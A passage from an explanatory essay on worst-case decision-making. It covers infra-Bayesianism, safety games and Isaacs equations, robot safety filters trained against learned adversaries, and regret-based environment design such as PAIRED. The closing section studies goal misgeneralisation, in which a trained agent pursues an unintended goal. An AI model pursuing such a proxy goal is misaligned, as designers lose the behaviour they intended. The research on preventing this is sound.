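Grünwald and Halpern also give a condition under which the difference disappears. A set of distributions is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the weather odds from one member, the strike odds given rain from any member, and the strike odds given dry weather from any member. With a rectangular set, any policy that is optimal after updating is also optimal beforehand. The guard's set is not rectangular. It contains a distribution in which strikes never hit A in the rain and another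 in which they never hit A in dry weather, but combining the two gives a distribution in which strikes never hit A, which contradicts the known frequency of one half.

When a set is not rectangular, ignoring the observation is sometimes the best policy, as it is for the guard in the first game. Ignoring it is best whenever the set contains, for every overall frequency of strikes it allows, a member with that frequency in which strikes are independent of the weather.

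Sometimes it is wrong both to update on new information and to ignore it. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant doesn't know which door the host prefers to open when the car is behind door 1. Always switching loses only one time in three, and it remains the best plan in the first game even if switching has a small cost. A contestant who ignored the open door would see no reason to pay that cost and would stay. A contestant who updated the whole set would switch only about half the time, because the host may be one who always opens this door when possible, which makes the remaining doors equally likely. But such a host can't make the remaining doors equally likely whichever door he opens. If he always opens door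 2 when possible, then opening door 3 proves that the car is behind door 2, and a contestant who plans before the host acts can take this into account.

The right game depends on what the set represents. If an enemy can see the rain and aim accordingly, the guard should assume that the opponent chooses after seeing it. If the link between rain and strikes is fixed but unknown to the guard, no opponent is reacting to the rain, and the morning plan is better.

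### Infra-Bayesianism

A decision-maker who uses a single fixed set of distributions can prepare for the worst one in it but cannot learn that a smaller set would do. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, combines such sets with learning. Its main motivation is that a learning agent is usually much simpler than the world around it. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment, and the usual guarantees require one of those descriptions to be exactly right. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that this requirement is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because any family of models that included an exact description would be far too large to use.

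An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the behaviour of the people around it fits only a set of distributions, and those people may react to what the robot did earlier. Within each hypothesis, an imaginary opponent nicknamed "Murphy" picks the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. Across the hypotheses there is an ordinary prior. If hypothesis *h* has prior weight *w*ₕ and allows the set *Q*ₕ, the agent minimises

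Σ *w*ₕ × (max over *q* in *Q*ₕ of *H*(*p*, *q*)).

Suppose the guard has two hypotheses. Under the first, at most a fifth of strikes fall on A, and under the second, any pattern of strikes is possible. If the first has weight *w*, always protecting B scores 1.8*w* + 9(1 − *w*), while protecting A three nights in four scores 2.25. The guard should always protect B only if *w* is above 15/16. For a single decision, the guard can get the same answer by merging the hypotheses into one set, in which the chance of a strike on A can be as high as 0.2*w* + (1 − *w*). This upper limit is one quarter when *w* = 15/16. Keeping the hypotheses separate matters once the guard starts to learn, because evidence can then shift weight from one to the other.

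Learning requires a rule for updating, and the theory's rule is consistent with the guard's morning plan. Under the rule Aryal and colleagues describe, each distribution keeps only the branch that agrees with the observation, scaled by the probability that distribution gave the observation. The rule then adds the expected result on the branches that did not happen as a constant, which can differ from one distribution to another.

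In the rain example, let *y* be the chance of a strike on A in the rain, so that it is 1 − *y* in dry weather. The guard had planned to stand at A on dry nights, which costs 3*y* on average, and half of all nights are dry. When it rains, the guard compares policies by

½ × [9(1 − *x*)*y* + 3*x*(1 − *y*)] + ½ × 3*y*.

If the guard stays at A (*x* = 1), this comes to 1.5 for every *y*. If the guard switches to three nights in four, Murphy sets *y* to 1 and the total rises to 2.625. So the guard stays at A. The constant changes the result because, to make rain dangerous for A, Murphy would have had to make dry nights dangerous for B, and the guard's score includes both.

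### What the theory guarantees

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that acts for *T* rounds and receives a reward in each. A hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within the options it allows. Murphy may pick a different option every round and react to everything the agent has done. Let *V*ₕ be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew hypothesis *h* to be true but not what Murphy would do. The agent's shortfall is

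*T* × *V*ₕ − (expected total reward).

They call this quantity regret, but they measure it against what the agent could have guaranteed rather than the best it could have done in the circumstances. They chose this benchmark partly because the usual one, the best fixed policy in hindsight, can force regret to grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

For suitable classes of hypotheses, the shortfall grows more slowly than *T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This holds for every true hypothesis, and more than one may be true. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, so a guard who learns in this way will in the long run lose at most 2.25 a night on average. If no more than a fifth of strikes fall on A, that limit drops to 1.8. The guard can achieve this by standing at B while the share of past strikes on A stays near or below a fifth, and protecting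 A three nights in four once the share is clearly higher.

The guarantee concerns long-run performance, and achieving it can require a lot of computation. For one family of problems, in which the reward is a linear function of the action and the outcome, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, so after 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

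Kosoy and Pathak use a slower algorithm as a warm-up to show how an agent can learn the set of average outcomes that Murphy can produce for each action. The agent keeps an estimate of this set and takes the action with the best worst case under it. It repeats that action many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the estimate, the agent enlarges the estimate to include it. The agent may never discover everything Murphy could have done, but options that Murphy never uses cannot lower the reward.

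Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems in which the state does not change. In their main test, one of two slot machines pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 units when it plays the better machine, while a safe world has no such losses. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents start with a definite probability of risk. The paper measures regret in the usual way, against the best policy for the actual world.

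| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent, because it kept avoiding a machine that was nearly always harmless. The experiment shows how much regret caution can add, but it doesn't show which agent would do better in practice, because that depends on how often priors are as wrong as the one in the third row.

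### The objection from sudden death

Some readers of Kosoy and Appel's work objected that planning for the worst case makes an agent fixate on disasters it can do nothing about. In the worst case, a person dies of a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody sensible chooses policies by how well they do in that case.

Kosoy replies that the theory assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Strokes can be rare under one hypothesis, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. A hypothesis under which every policy leads to doom does not affect which policy is best, because it adds the same constant to every policy's score.

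The flood that does 10 units of damage wherever the guard stands illustrates the reply. When the flood was in the same set as the strikes, the guard had no reason to prefer either site. When it is a separate hypothesis with its own prior weight, it raises every score equally, and the guard protects A three nights in four. This answer is also less sensitive to small changes in the damage. When the flood did half a unit less damage with the guard at B, a guard following the ordinary minimax rule went there every night. With separate hypotheses, the guard goes to B every night only if the flood's prior weight is above 18/19, about 95 per cent.

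The reply therefore depends on how the modeller divides possibilities into hypotheses. An agent whose only hypothesis allowed both strokes and ordinary life, with no limit on the chance of a stroke, would still fixate on the stroke. The reply also does not cover hypotheses in which disaster depends on what the agent does. If the guard gave a weight of one in a million to the idea that standing at A causes 100 million units of harm, this would add 100 units to the score of always protecting A, and the guard would never go there. An ordinary Bayesian guard who took the idea seriously would make the same choice, so assuming the worst does not cause this problem.

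## Keeping a system safe over time against a hostile environment

In most versions of the guard's problem, tonight's post doesn't limit what the guard can do tomorrow. Flying a plane or running a power station is harder, because an action that does no harm now can make harm unavoidable later. Models of such systems track a state, which contains everything about the system's present condition that affects its future, such as a car's position and speed.

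In a safety game, the controller chooses an action at each step, the opponent then chooses a disturbance, and the two choices determine the next state. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as collisions. The controller loses if the system ever enters one of them and wins otherwise.

A system can be safe now but unable to stay safe. For example, a car heading for a wall one metre away at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but no driver could stop it in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the states that meet the safety requirement now from the smaller set in which a controller can keep meeting it whatever disturbances occur. This smaller set is the winning region.

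### Finding the winning region

The calculation starts with all the safe states and deletes those from which the opponent can force an exit, meaning that every action leaves some disturbance that takes the system out of the set. Each deletion shrinks the set and may expose other states, so the calculation repeats until a round deletes nothing. If *W*ₙ is the set after *n* rounds, then

*W*ₙ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₙ with some action that keeps the next state in *W*ₙ under every disturbance.

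Suppose the water in a tank can be at level 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The tank runs dry at 0 and overflows at 4, so both levels are unsafe. At each step the controller can raise or lower the level by 1 or leave it alone, and then a disturbance can change it. If disturbances change the level by at most 1, the controller can bring the water to level 2 from any safe level, and the disturbance then leaves it at 1, 2 or 3. The first round deletes nothing, so the winning region is levels 1 to 3, and returning to level 2 at every step is a winning policy.

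If disturbances can be as large as 2, the first round deletes every level, so the winning region is empty. The opponent can push the water from level 2 to 0 or 4, and from level 1 or 3 past the nearer limit.

A taller tank only delays the loss. If the unsafe levels are 0 and 8 and disturbances can still be as large as 2, the first round deletes levels 1 and 7, the second deletes 2 and 6, and the third deletes the rest. If a level is deleted in round n, the opponent needs n steps to force a failure from there. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes the same calculation from the opponent's side, as a set of lost states that grows outwards from the unsafe ones. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), the amount of computation is proportional to the number of possible moves, so a computer can handle games with very many states.

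*Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that from every starting state in a finite game of this kind, one side or the other has a winning strategy. Neither side needs to randomise, because the opponent sees each action before replying.

Hiding its action from the opponent would help the tank's controller very little. Suppose disturbances can be as large as 2, but the opponent must choose each one before seeing the controller's action. From level 2, the controller could move to 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the opponent would push in the wrong direction half the time. But the water would then be at 3 or 1, where a push of 2 towards the nearer limit causes a failure whatever the controller does next.

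### What each verdict tells a designer

Suppose an opponent still chooses the ordinary disturbances of at most 1, but at each step, with probability 0.002, a random shock of 2, up or down, replaces the ordinary disturbance. The controller must keep returning to level 2 to withstand the ordinary disturbances, and from level 2 a shock in either direction causes failure. If the shocks are independent, the tank stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

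| Assumption about shocks of 2 | Result from levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| They never happen | Safe forever |
| They happen at random, with probability 0.002 a step | Survives 100 steps 82% of the time, and 1,000 steps 13.5% of the time |
| The opponent can cause one whenever it likes | Fails at the first step |

The first result guarantees safety against every sequence of disturbances of at most 1, however long or badly timed. It doesn't depend on how often disturbances occur, but it doesn't cover larger ones. A designer who certified the tank on this basis could be right about the disturbances it covers and still see nearly one tank in five fail within 100 steps.

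The last result means that no improvement to the control software can guarantee safety, so the designer has to change the equipment or accept a weaker requirement. A pump that could shift the level by 2 would not be enough, because a shock from level 2 would still reach an unsafe level. A taller tank with the old pump would also fail eventually. Making both changes would work. With the stronger pump and unsafe levels at 0 and 6, the controller can always return the water to level 3, and a shock of 2 then leaves it between 1 and 5. The empty winning region does not show how urgent the problem is, because the region would also be empty if shocks came once a century.

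The middle result indicates how urgent the problem is only if the assumed shock probability of 0.002 per step is right. If the true probability were 0.004, the chance of surviving 100 steps would fall to 67 per cent. The assumption of independence matters less. No matter how the shocks cluster, the probability of at least one in 100 steps can't exceed 100 × 0.002 = 20 per cent, so the tank has at least an 80 per cent chance of surviving.

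Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, argue for the worst-case standard in systems that could hurt people. Engineers certify a lift for all loads up to 300 kilograms, not for 95 per cent of them. They respond to the objection that worst-case design is too cautious by saying that "worst case" means the worst case within a specified set, and a designer who finds a robot too cautious can remove the unwanted scenarios from the set. This is a good answer to the charge of inherent pessimism, but someone still has to decide which scenarios belong in the set. For the tank, that decision depends on how probable shocks of 2 are.

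### The Isaacs equation

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a computer can't list every possible state. It also helps to know how narrowly a controller avoids failure, not just whether it does. Both problems lead to an equation named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and other games of continuous motion in the 1950s.

The designer first gives each state *x* a safety margin *g*(*x*), which is negative in unsafe states and positive in safe ones. For a car, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. Let *V*(*x*) be the smallest margin that will ever occur if the game starts at *x* and both sides play as well as possible. If *f*(*x*, *a*, *d*) is the state that follows action *a* and disturbance *d*, then

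*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *a* of min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *d*)) }.

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst future margin. The order of the maximum and minimum means the opponent chooses after seeing the action. The winning region is the set of states where *V* is at least zero.

In the five-level tank, let the margin be −1 at levels 0 and 4, 1 at levels 1 and 3, and 2 at level 2. With disturbances of at most 1, *V* is 1 at levels 1, 2 and 3. At level 2, *V* is lower than the margin because the opponent can always push the water to level 1 or 3. With disturbances of 2, *V* is −1 everywhere.

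The equation has more than one solution, because setting the value to −1 everywhere also satisfies it when disturbances are small. The correct solution is the largest one. A computer finds it by starting from *g* and lowering the values until they stop changing, much as the deletion algorithm starts with all the safe states.

For continuous systems, the computer divides the state space into a grid and solves the equation at each point. *Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games* (Gleirscher, 2025) proves conditions under which a controller computed this way will keep the system safe and bring it to its goal within a set number of steps. The paper also shows that controls strong enough to cancel any disturbance are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A vehicle with weaker controls may complete a short trip, and one that can cancel every gust may be blocked because no gap between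 the obstacles is wide enough.

The main limitation is the size of the system, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Nguyen and colleagues put the practical limit at five or six variables, whereas an accurate model of a drone needs 12 and one of a walking robot needs 30 to 50.

### Games with both chance and an opponent

The 82 per cent figure for the tank comes from a mixed model, in which an opponent chooses the small disturbances and the shocks are random. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues study a general form of such models in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*. In their reach-avoid game, the controller must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. At each step the controller acts, the opponent sees the action and responds, and random noise then helps determine the next state.

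Let *J*ₙ(*x*) be the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee from state *x* with *n* steps left. It is 1 if *x* is in the target and 0 if *x* is unsafe. Elsewhere it is 0 when no steps are left, and otherwise

*J*ₙ(*x*) = max over *a* of min over *d* of the average of *J*ₙ₋₁(next state),

where the average is over the noise. Kamgarpour and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this calculation gives the right probability and that some policy without randomisation achieves it. For the tank, where the task is only to survive, the same reasoning multiplies the guaranteed probability by 0.998 at each step.

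One example is a small helicopter that has one second to get into position above a moving ground vehicle. Errors in the helicopter's motion are random, but the vehicle may accelerate in whichever way is worst for the helicopter, up to 0.4 metres per second squared. From some starting positions and speeds, the helicopter can guarantee at least an 80 per cent chance of success however the vehicle moves. The calculation treats the two horizontal directions separately, so this figure applies to one direction at a time. A start with exactly an 80 per cent guarantee in each direction would give at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent for both.

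The distinction between noise and opponent matters because the guarantee depends on how accurate the probabilities assigned to the noise are. If an enemy could influence the wind, the 80 per cent figure would no longer hold.

### Counting the disturbances a system can survive

Some faults are inconvenient to model as either chance or malice. A robot arm may occasionally fail to grip an object for reasons nobody has fully modelled. Nobody causes the failure deliberately, but engineers may have no reliable probability for it. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, by Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, builds on an approach by Dallal, Neider and Tabuada that counts how many such faults a controller can survive. An optimally resilient strategy survives as many as possible from every state.

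In the five-level tank, the controller can withstand small disturbances forever but cannot survive a single shock of 2. It can survive some shocks in the taller tank, where the unsafe levels are 0 and 8. If an opponent chooses disturbances of at most 1 except at a few steps, when a shock of 2 occurs instead, the controller can survive two shocks from levels 3 to 5, one from levels 2 and 6, and none from levels 1 and 7. These counts are for shocks that come at the worst times and in the worst directions, and they don't depend on any assumption about how often shocks occur.

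A designer who later learns the shock rate can turn the count into a probability. At 0.002 shocks per step, the probability of three or more independent shocks in 100 steps is about 0.1 per cent, so a tank that starts at level 4 survives at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

For games with finitely many states, finding the most resilient strategy takes only moderately more work than solving the ordinary game. Games with infinitely many states may not have a most resilient strategy. Suppose the operator chooses the height of the tank before the game starts, with no upper limit. Any given number of shocks can be survived with a tall enough tank, but no single tank can survive every number. Neider and colleagues show that a most resilient strategy always exists in pushdown games, which model programs that call themselves and can be used to study, for example, how many errors such a program can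 tolerate. Their method for calculating how many shocks can be survived in these games takes triply exponential time, so it is impractical for large programs.

### Training an opponent for a robot

A robot usually has a task policy, which chooses actions to complete a task, and it can be hard to make every such policy safe. Engineers can instead add a safety filter, which replaces the task policy's action with a safe one whenever that action would put safety at risk. The filter protects against the worst case, while engineers can design the task policy to perform well in ordinary conditions. A perfect filter would block only actions that could take the system out of the winning region, but for most robots nobody can compute that region exactly.

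*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) approximates it with three neural networks trained on simulated safety games. The critic estimates *V*, a second network chooses control actions that raise the estimate, and a third chooses disturbances that lower it. The disturbance network learns faster than the controller, which preserves the disturbance network's advantage of moving second. Training also draws opponents from a leaderboard of successful earlier disturbance policies, so that the controller doesn't learn to beat only the latest one.

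The method was tested on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compare the results with an exact solution on a grid of 91 million points. The learned controller was much more robust than one trained on random disturbances, which prepare a controller for average conditions rather than the worst. The learned controller still failed from 10.4 per cent of the states in the true winning region, so the filter needs a further check before it relies on the controller.

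The most cautious check simulates the proposed action followed by a period under the learned safety policy. It then calculates every state the system could reach during the simulation under any permitted disturbance. If none of these states is unsafe, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. Hsu and colleagues compared this check with two simpler ones, using the exact worst-case disturbance and 395 starting states from which the task policy alone would fail.

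| How the filter checks an action | Safe runs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the critic's estimate of *V* is positive | 94% | None |
| Simulates one match against the learned disturbance | 99% | None |
| Considers every permitted disturbance for 50 steps | 100% | Proved for at least 51 steps |

The proof covers 51 steps from the last successful check, and each new success restarts the count. Guaranteeing safety forever also requires that the simulated plan always end in a set of states where a known controller can stay safe. The proof doesn't depend on how well the networks have learned, because a poor safety policy only makes the filter block more actions. It does require a correct bound on the disturbances and on the errors from simplifying the car's equations. In the experiments, Hsu and colleagues allowed for those errors by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5 per cent, so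 the theorem applies to the tests only if that margin was large enough.

### Gameplay filters

Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to four-legged robots with 36 state variables. Their gameplay filter uses the check that takes less computation, a single simulated match. Before allowing an action, the filter simulates the next three seconds, with the learned safety policy taking over after the action and the learned adversary pushing the robot. It allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling.

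A match gives stronger evidence when the simulated robot falls than when it stays up. A fall proves that some permitted disturbance would defeat the plan, provided the simulator is accurate, but if the robot stays up, a better opponent might still have knocked it over. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that without stronger theoretical guarantees, the filter should not be the only safeguard for a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

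The robot trained on flat ground, where the adversary could push anywhere on its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. In the physical tests, the researchers pulled one robot by a rope and made it walk over a slope and foam mounds, which the training had not included.

| Controller | Runs without a fall, with tugs | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
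| Filter using the critic's estimate | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

All three falls with the gameplay filter followed tugs of at least 52.7 newtons. The researchers pulled the rope by hand, so the forces differed between controllers and the comparison is only rough. On uneven ground, successful runs took longer with the filter, averaging 41 seconds compared with 16 without it. On a second robot, the filter prevented a fall in eight runs out of ten, only one more than the manufacturer's walking controller.

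The filter did much worse in a simulated test, for which Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter. The robot stayed up in only 3 per cent of 1,000 games against this adversary, compared with 84 per cent against random pushes. The test shows that success against random disturbances, or against a person with a rope, is weak evidence about the worst case, though it doesn't show how many of the falls a perfect controller could have prevented. Random testing is very unlikely to find the most damaging sequence among so many possible pushes.

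### What later work proves and tests

The basic filter switches abruptly from the task policy to the safety policy. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the switch with a gradual limit. Its filter considers only actions that keep the worst-case margin from falling too quickly, and picks the one closest to the task policy's choice. For example, a designer might let the robot give up at most a tenth of its remaining margin at each step.

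This rule provably keeps a system safe when starting from any state in the winning region, provided the filter has the exact solution of the Isaacs equation. For a walking robot, the filter has only a learned approximation, which the proof doesn't cover. In 50 simulated runs against a trained adversary, the robot stayed safe in every run with the new filter, in 38 per cent with a filter that switches, and in 16 per cent with no filter.

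A disturbance can also ruin a robot's performance without making it unsafe. Li and colleagues therefore train a controller against two adversaries, one attacking safety and the other attacking the task. Inside the winning region, where the controller can guarantee safety, it tries to maximize the worst-case reward using only actions that preserve safety. Outside that region, it tries to minimize the safety violation. They prove that the procedure finds the best policies in games with finitely many states and actions. They support the neural-network version only with tests, in which it outperformed every method they compared it with.

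*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a safety filter makes a robot easier to beat in a contest. In its touchdown game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first train a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot unsafe, and then train the playing policy with the filter in place.

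When the filters are perfect and both players use only actions that are certain to be safe, an equilibrium of the filtered game is provably also an equilibrium of the original game. Neither player could do better by switching to another safe policy. The proof does not cover an opponent who gains an advantage by taking risks, or a filter that is only approximately right. With learned filters, the method won more simulated games than eight alternatives, and a real robot also played well against a human opponent.

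In all these methods the opponent learns how to act, but people still decide what it can do. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) makes this point about ISAACS and extends adversarial training to systems whose disturbances are hard to specify by hand. For the four-legged robots, the designers chose the 50-newton limit and left uneven ground out of the model. The robot's success on the slope and the foam mounds is encouraging, but even an exact solution of the game would not have guaranteed it, because the game did not include such terrain.

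## Training agents against a hostile environment

The opponents used to train the walking robots could push them but couldn't change the ground or the task. Some researchers instead let the opponent design the whole environment in which an agent learns.

Agents usually learn through reinforcement learning. An agent, here a computer program that chooses actions, tries different actions and receives a numerical reward. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it learns only from the situations it meets. If it never meets a locked door, for example, training won't teach it what keys are for.

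### Friend, foe or chance

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that nothing in the environment is trying to help or harm the agent. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms where this assumption is false. In their "friend or foe" test, the agent enters a room and chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In a white room, the reward's location is random. In a green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its earlier ones and puts the reward in that box. In a red room, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the other box.

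With the friend, the agent should pick one box and stick to it. With the foe, it should choose at random, for the same reason as the guard. No single policy is best in both rooms, because sticking to one box earns every reward from the friend but none from the foe, while choosing at random earns half the rewards in either room. Leike and colleagues trained each agent separately in each room, but they wanted one algorithm that would learn well in all three.

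One of the algorithms, A2C, learned to choose at random where it needed to, and did almost as well in every room as the best fixed policy could. The other, Rainbow, estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the one with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves that help it explore. It did well with the friend and usually in the white room. In the red room it learned to randomise by walking into a wall until a random move happened to send it towards a box. This stopped working later in training, as the researchers' schedule cut the random moves to about one in a hundred.

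Randomising is safe against this foe but doesn't earn the most reward. The foe keeps a running average of how often the agent chooses each box, weighted towards recent rounds, and puts the reward in the box with the lower average. An agent that works out this rule can win every round after the first by alternating between the boxes. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) reports that ordinary Q-learning, a simpler relative of Rainbow, fails against such a foe but achieves the best possible rewards if the agent also learns to predict what the foe will do.

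However, the method of prediction has to suit the opponent. When Gallego and colleagues set their agent to play the game of Chicken against a more adaptive learner, the agent lost when it relied on counts of the opponent's past moves, but came out ahead once it also modelled how the opponent was predicting its own play. *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) extends this approach to agents that plan ahead. The gain over the minimax policy lasts only while the model of the opponent is right.

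### Three ways to choose training levels

The developer of a simulated maze may know that the walls, start and goal can be anywhere, but not which arrangements the agent will face later. Researchers call each complete arrangement, or scenario, a level. Someone has to choose which levels the agent will practise on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) compares three ways to choose them and matches each to a classical rule for making decisions without probabilities.

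| How training picks levels | Matching rule | Author of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Treat all scenarios as equally likely | Laplace |
| To minimise the agent's reward | Minimise worst-case harm | Wald |
| To maximise the agent's regret | Minimise worst-case regret | Savage |

Domain randomisation, which picks training levels at random, favours the policy with the highest average reward over all the levels. In a maze, randomly scattered blocks rarely form a wall, so the agent gets little practice at walking round one.

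The other two methods use an opponent, and three invented mazes show how their choices differ. The agent earns less reward for reaching the goal in a longer maze because it needs more steps. One of the mazes is sealed, with walls surrounding the goal.

| Maze | Best possible reward | Regret of an agent that solves no maze | Regret once it solves the short maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
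| Long | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has learned only the short maze earns nothing in the long maze or the sealed one, so a harm-maximising opponent may choose either. Once the agent can solve both open mazes, that opponent always chooses the sealed one, where no policy earns anything and the agent can learn nothing. The flood that did the same damage wherever the guard stood caused a similar problem. A regret-maximising opponent avoids the sealed maze as long as the agent has something left to learn. It starts with the short maze, where a beginner falls furthest below the best possible reward, and then moves on to the long one.

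In experiments by Dennis and colleagues, the harm-maximising opponent built mazes with unreachable goals, and agents trained against it learned to solve mazes no longer than those that randomly trained agents could solve. Another opponent applied twisting forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers gradually raised the opponent's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal strength. At full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

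Harm-maximising opponents can still work, as they did for the walking robots, whose designers had limited the force of each push so that a good controller had a chance. Without a carefully set limit, such an opponent can make the task unsolvable, as happened with the hopping robot. The hopping task stayed solvable against a regret-maximising opponent of the same nominal strength.

### PAIRED

To calculate regret, the opponent needs to know the best possible reward in a level, which is usually unknown for a newly built maze. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to use afterwards, the antagonist is a rival agent, and the builder designs the mazes. Each round has four steps:

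1. The builder places the agent's start, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. It adjusts the protagonist to lower this estimate, and adjusts the builder and the antagonist to raise it.

The builder earns nothing from a sealed maze, because both agents fail and the estimated regret is zero, or from a maze that both agents solve equally well. It gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, or can solve only slowly. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) explains that the builder gains most from the easiest such maze, because the antagonist earns more when it needs fewer steps. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

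Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the builder and the antagonist couldn't do better even by changing their strategies together, the protagonist's policy minimises worst-case regret. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. If the builder and the antagonist don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

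They also give a reason to minimise worst-case regret. Suppose that successes are worth 8 to 10 units and failures 0 to 2, and that some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Its regret is never more than 2. Any policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 6 there, so minimising worst-case regret rules it out. Minimising worst-case harm doesn't exclude such policies, because a single level where no policy can succeed can give every policy the same worst case. Random training may also produce a policy that fails in a rare level but does slightly better elsewhere.

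The researchers tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed to be hard. The table gives the share of attempts in which an agent reached the goal in two of these mazes, Labyrinth and Maze.

| Training levels chosen to | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Minimise reward | 10% | 0% |
| Be random | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained agents. The ranking of the methods matches the theory, although even the regret-trained agents failed more often than they succeeded. Jaques and Dennis report that an improved version later trained agents to navigate web pages, with a 75 per cent success rate on standard tasks.

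### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its abilities in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study whether the choice of training levels can prevent this.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze that gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top left corner. Running to the corner then earns the same reward as running to the cheese, so training on these levels does not favour either goal over the other. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else. The researchers call such levels distinguishing, and they ask what happens when these levels are rare in training but common afterwards.

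Their first theorem concerns training on a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it stops at some policy whose average reward is within *ε* of the best possible. Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in all the other levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most

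*α* × 1 + (1 − *α*) × 0 = *α*.

If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can stop at this policy. For example, suppose 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. Running to the corner lowers the average by at most 0.01, so training can stop there. If every level after training is distinguishing, and running to the corner loses 0.8 in each, the average loss rises to 0.8. The theorem shows only that training may stop at such a policy. Whether it does also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

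The second theorem concerns training that minimises worst-case regret. The mouse sees the whole maze before it moves, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within *ε* of this minimum, then for any mixture of levels that the mouse meets later,

average loss ≤ worst-case regret ≤ *ε*.

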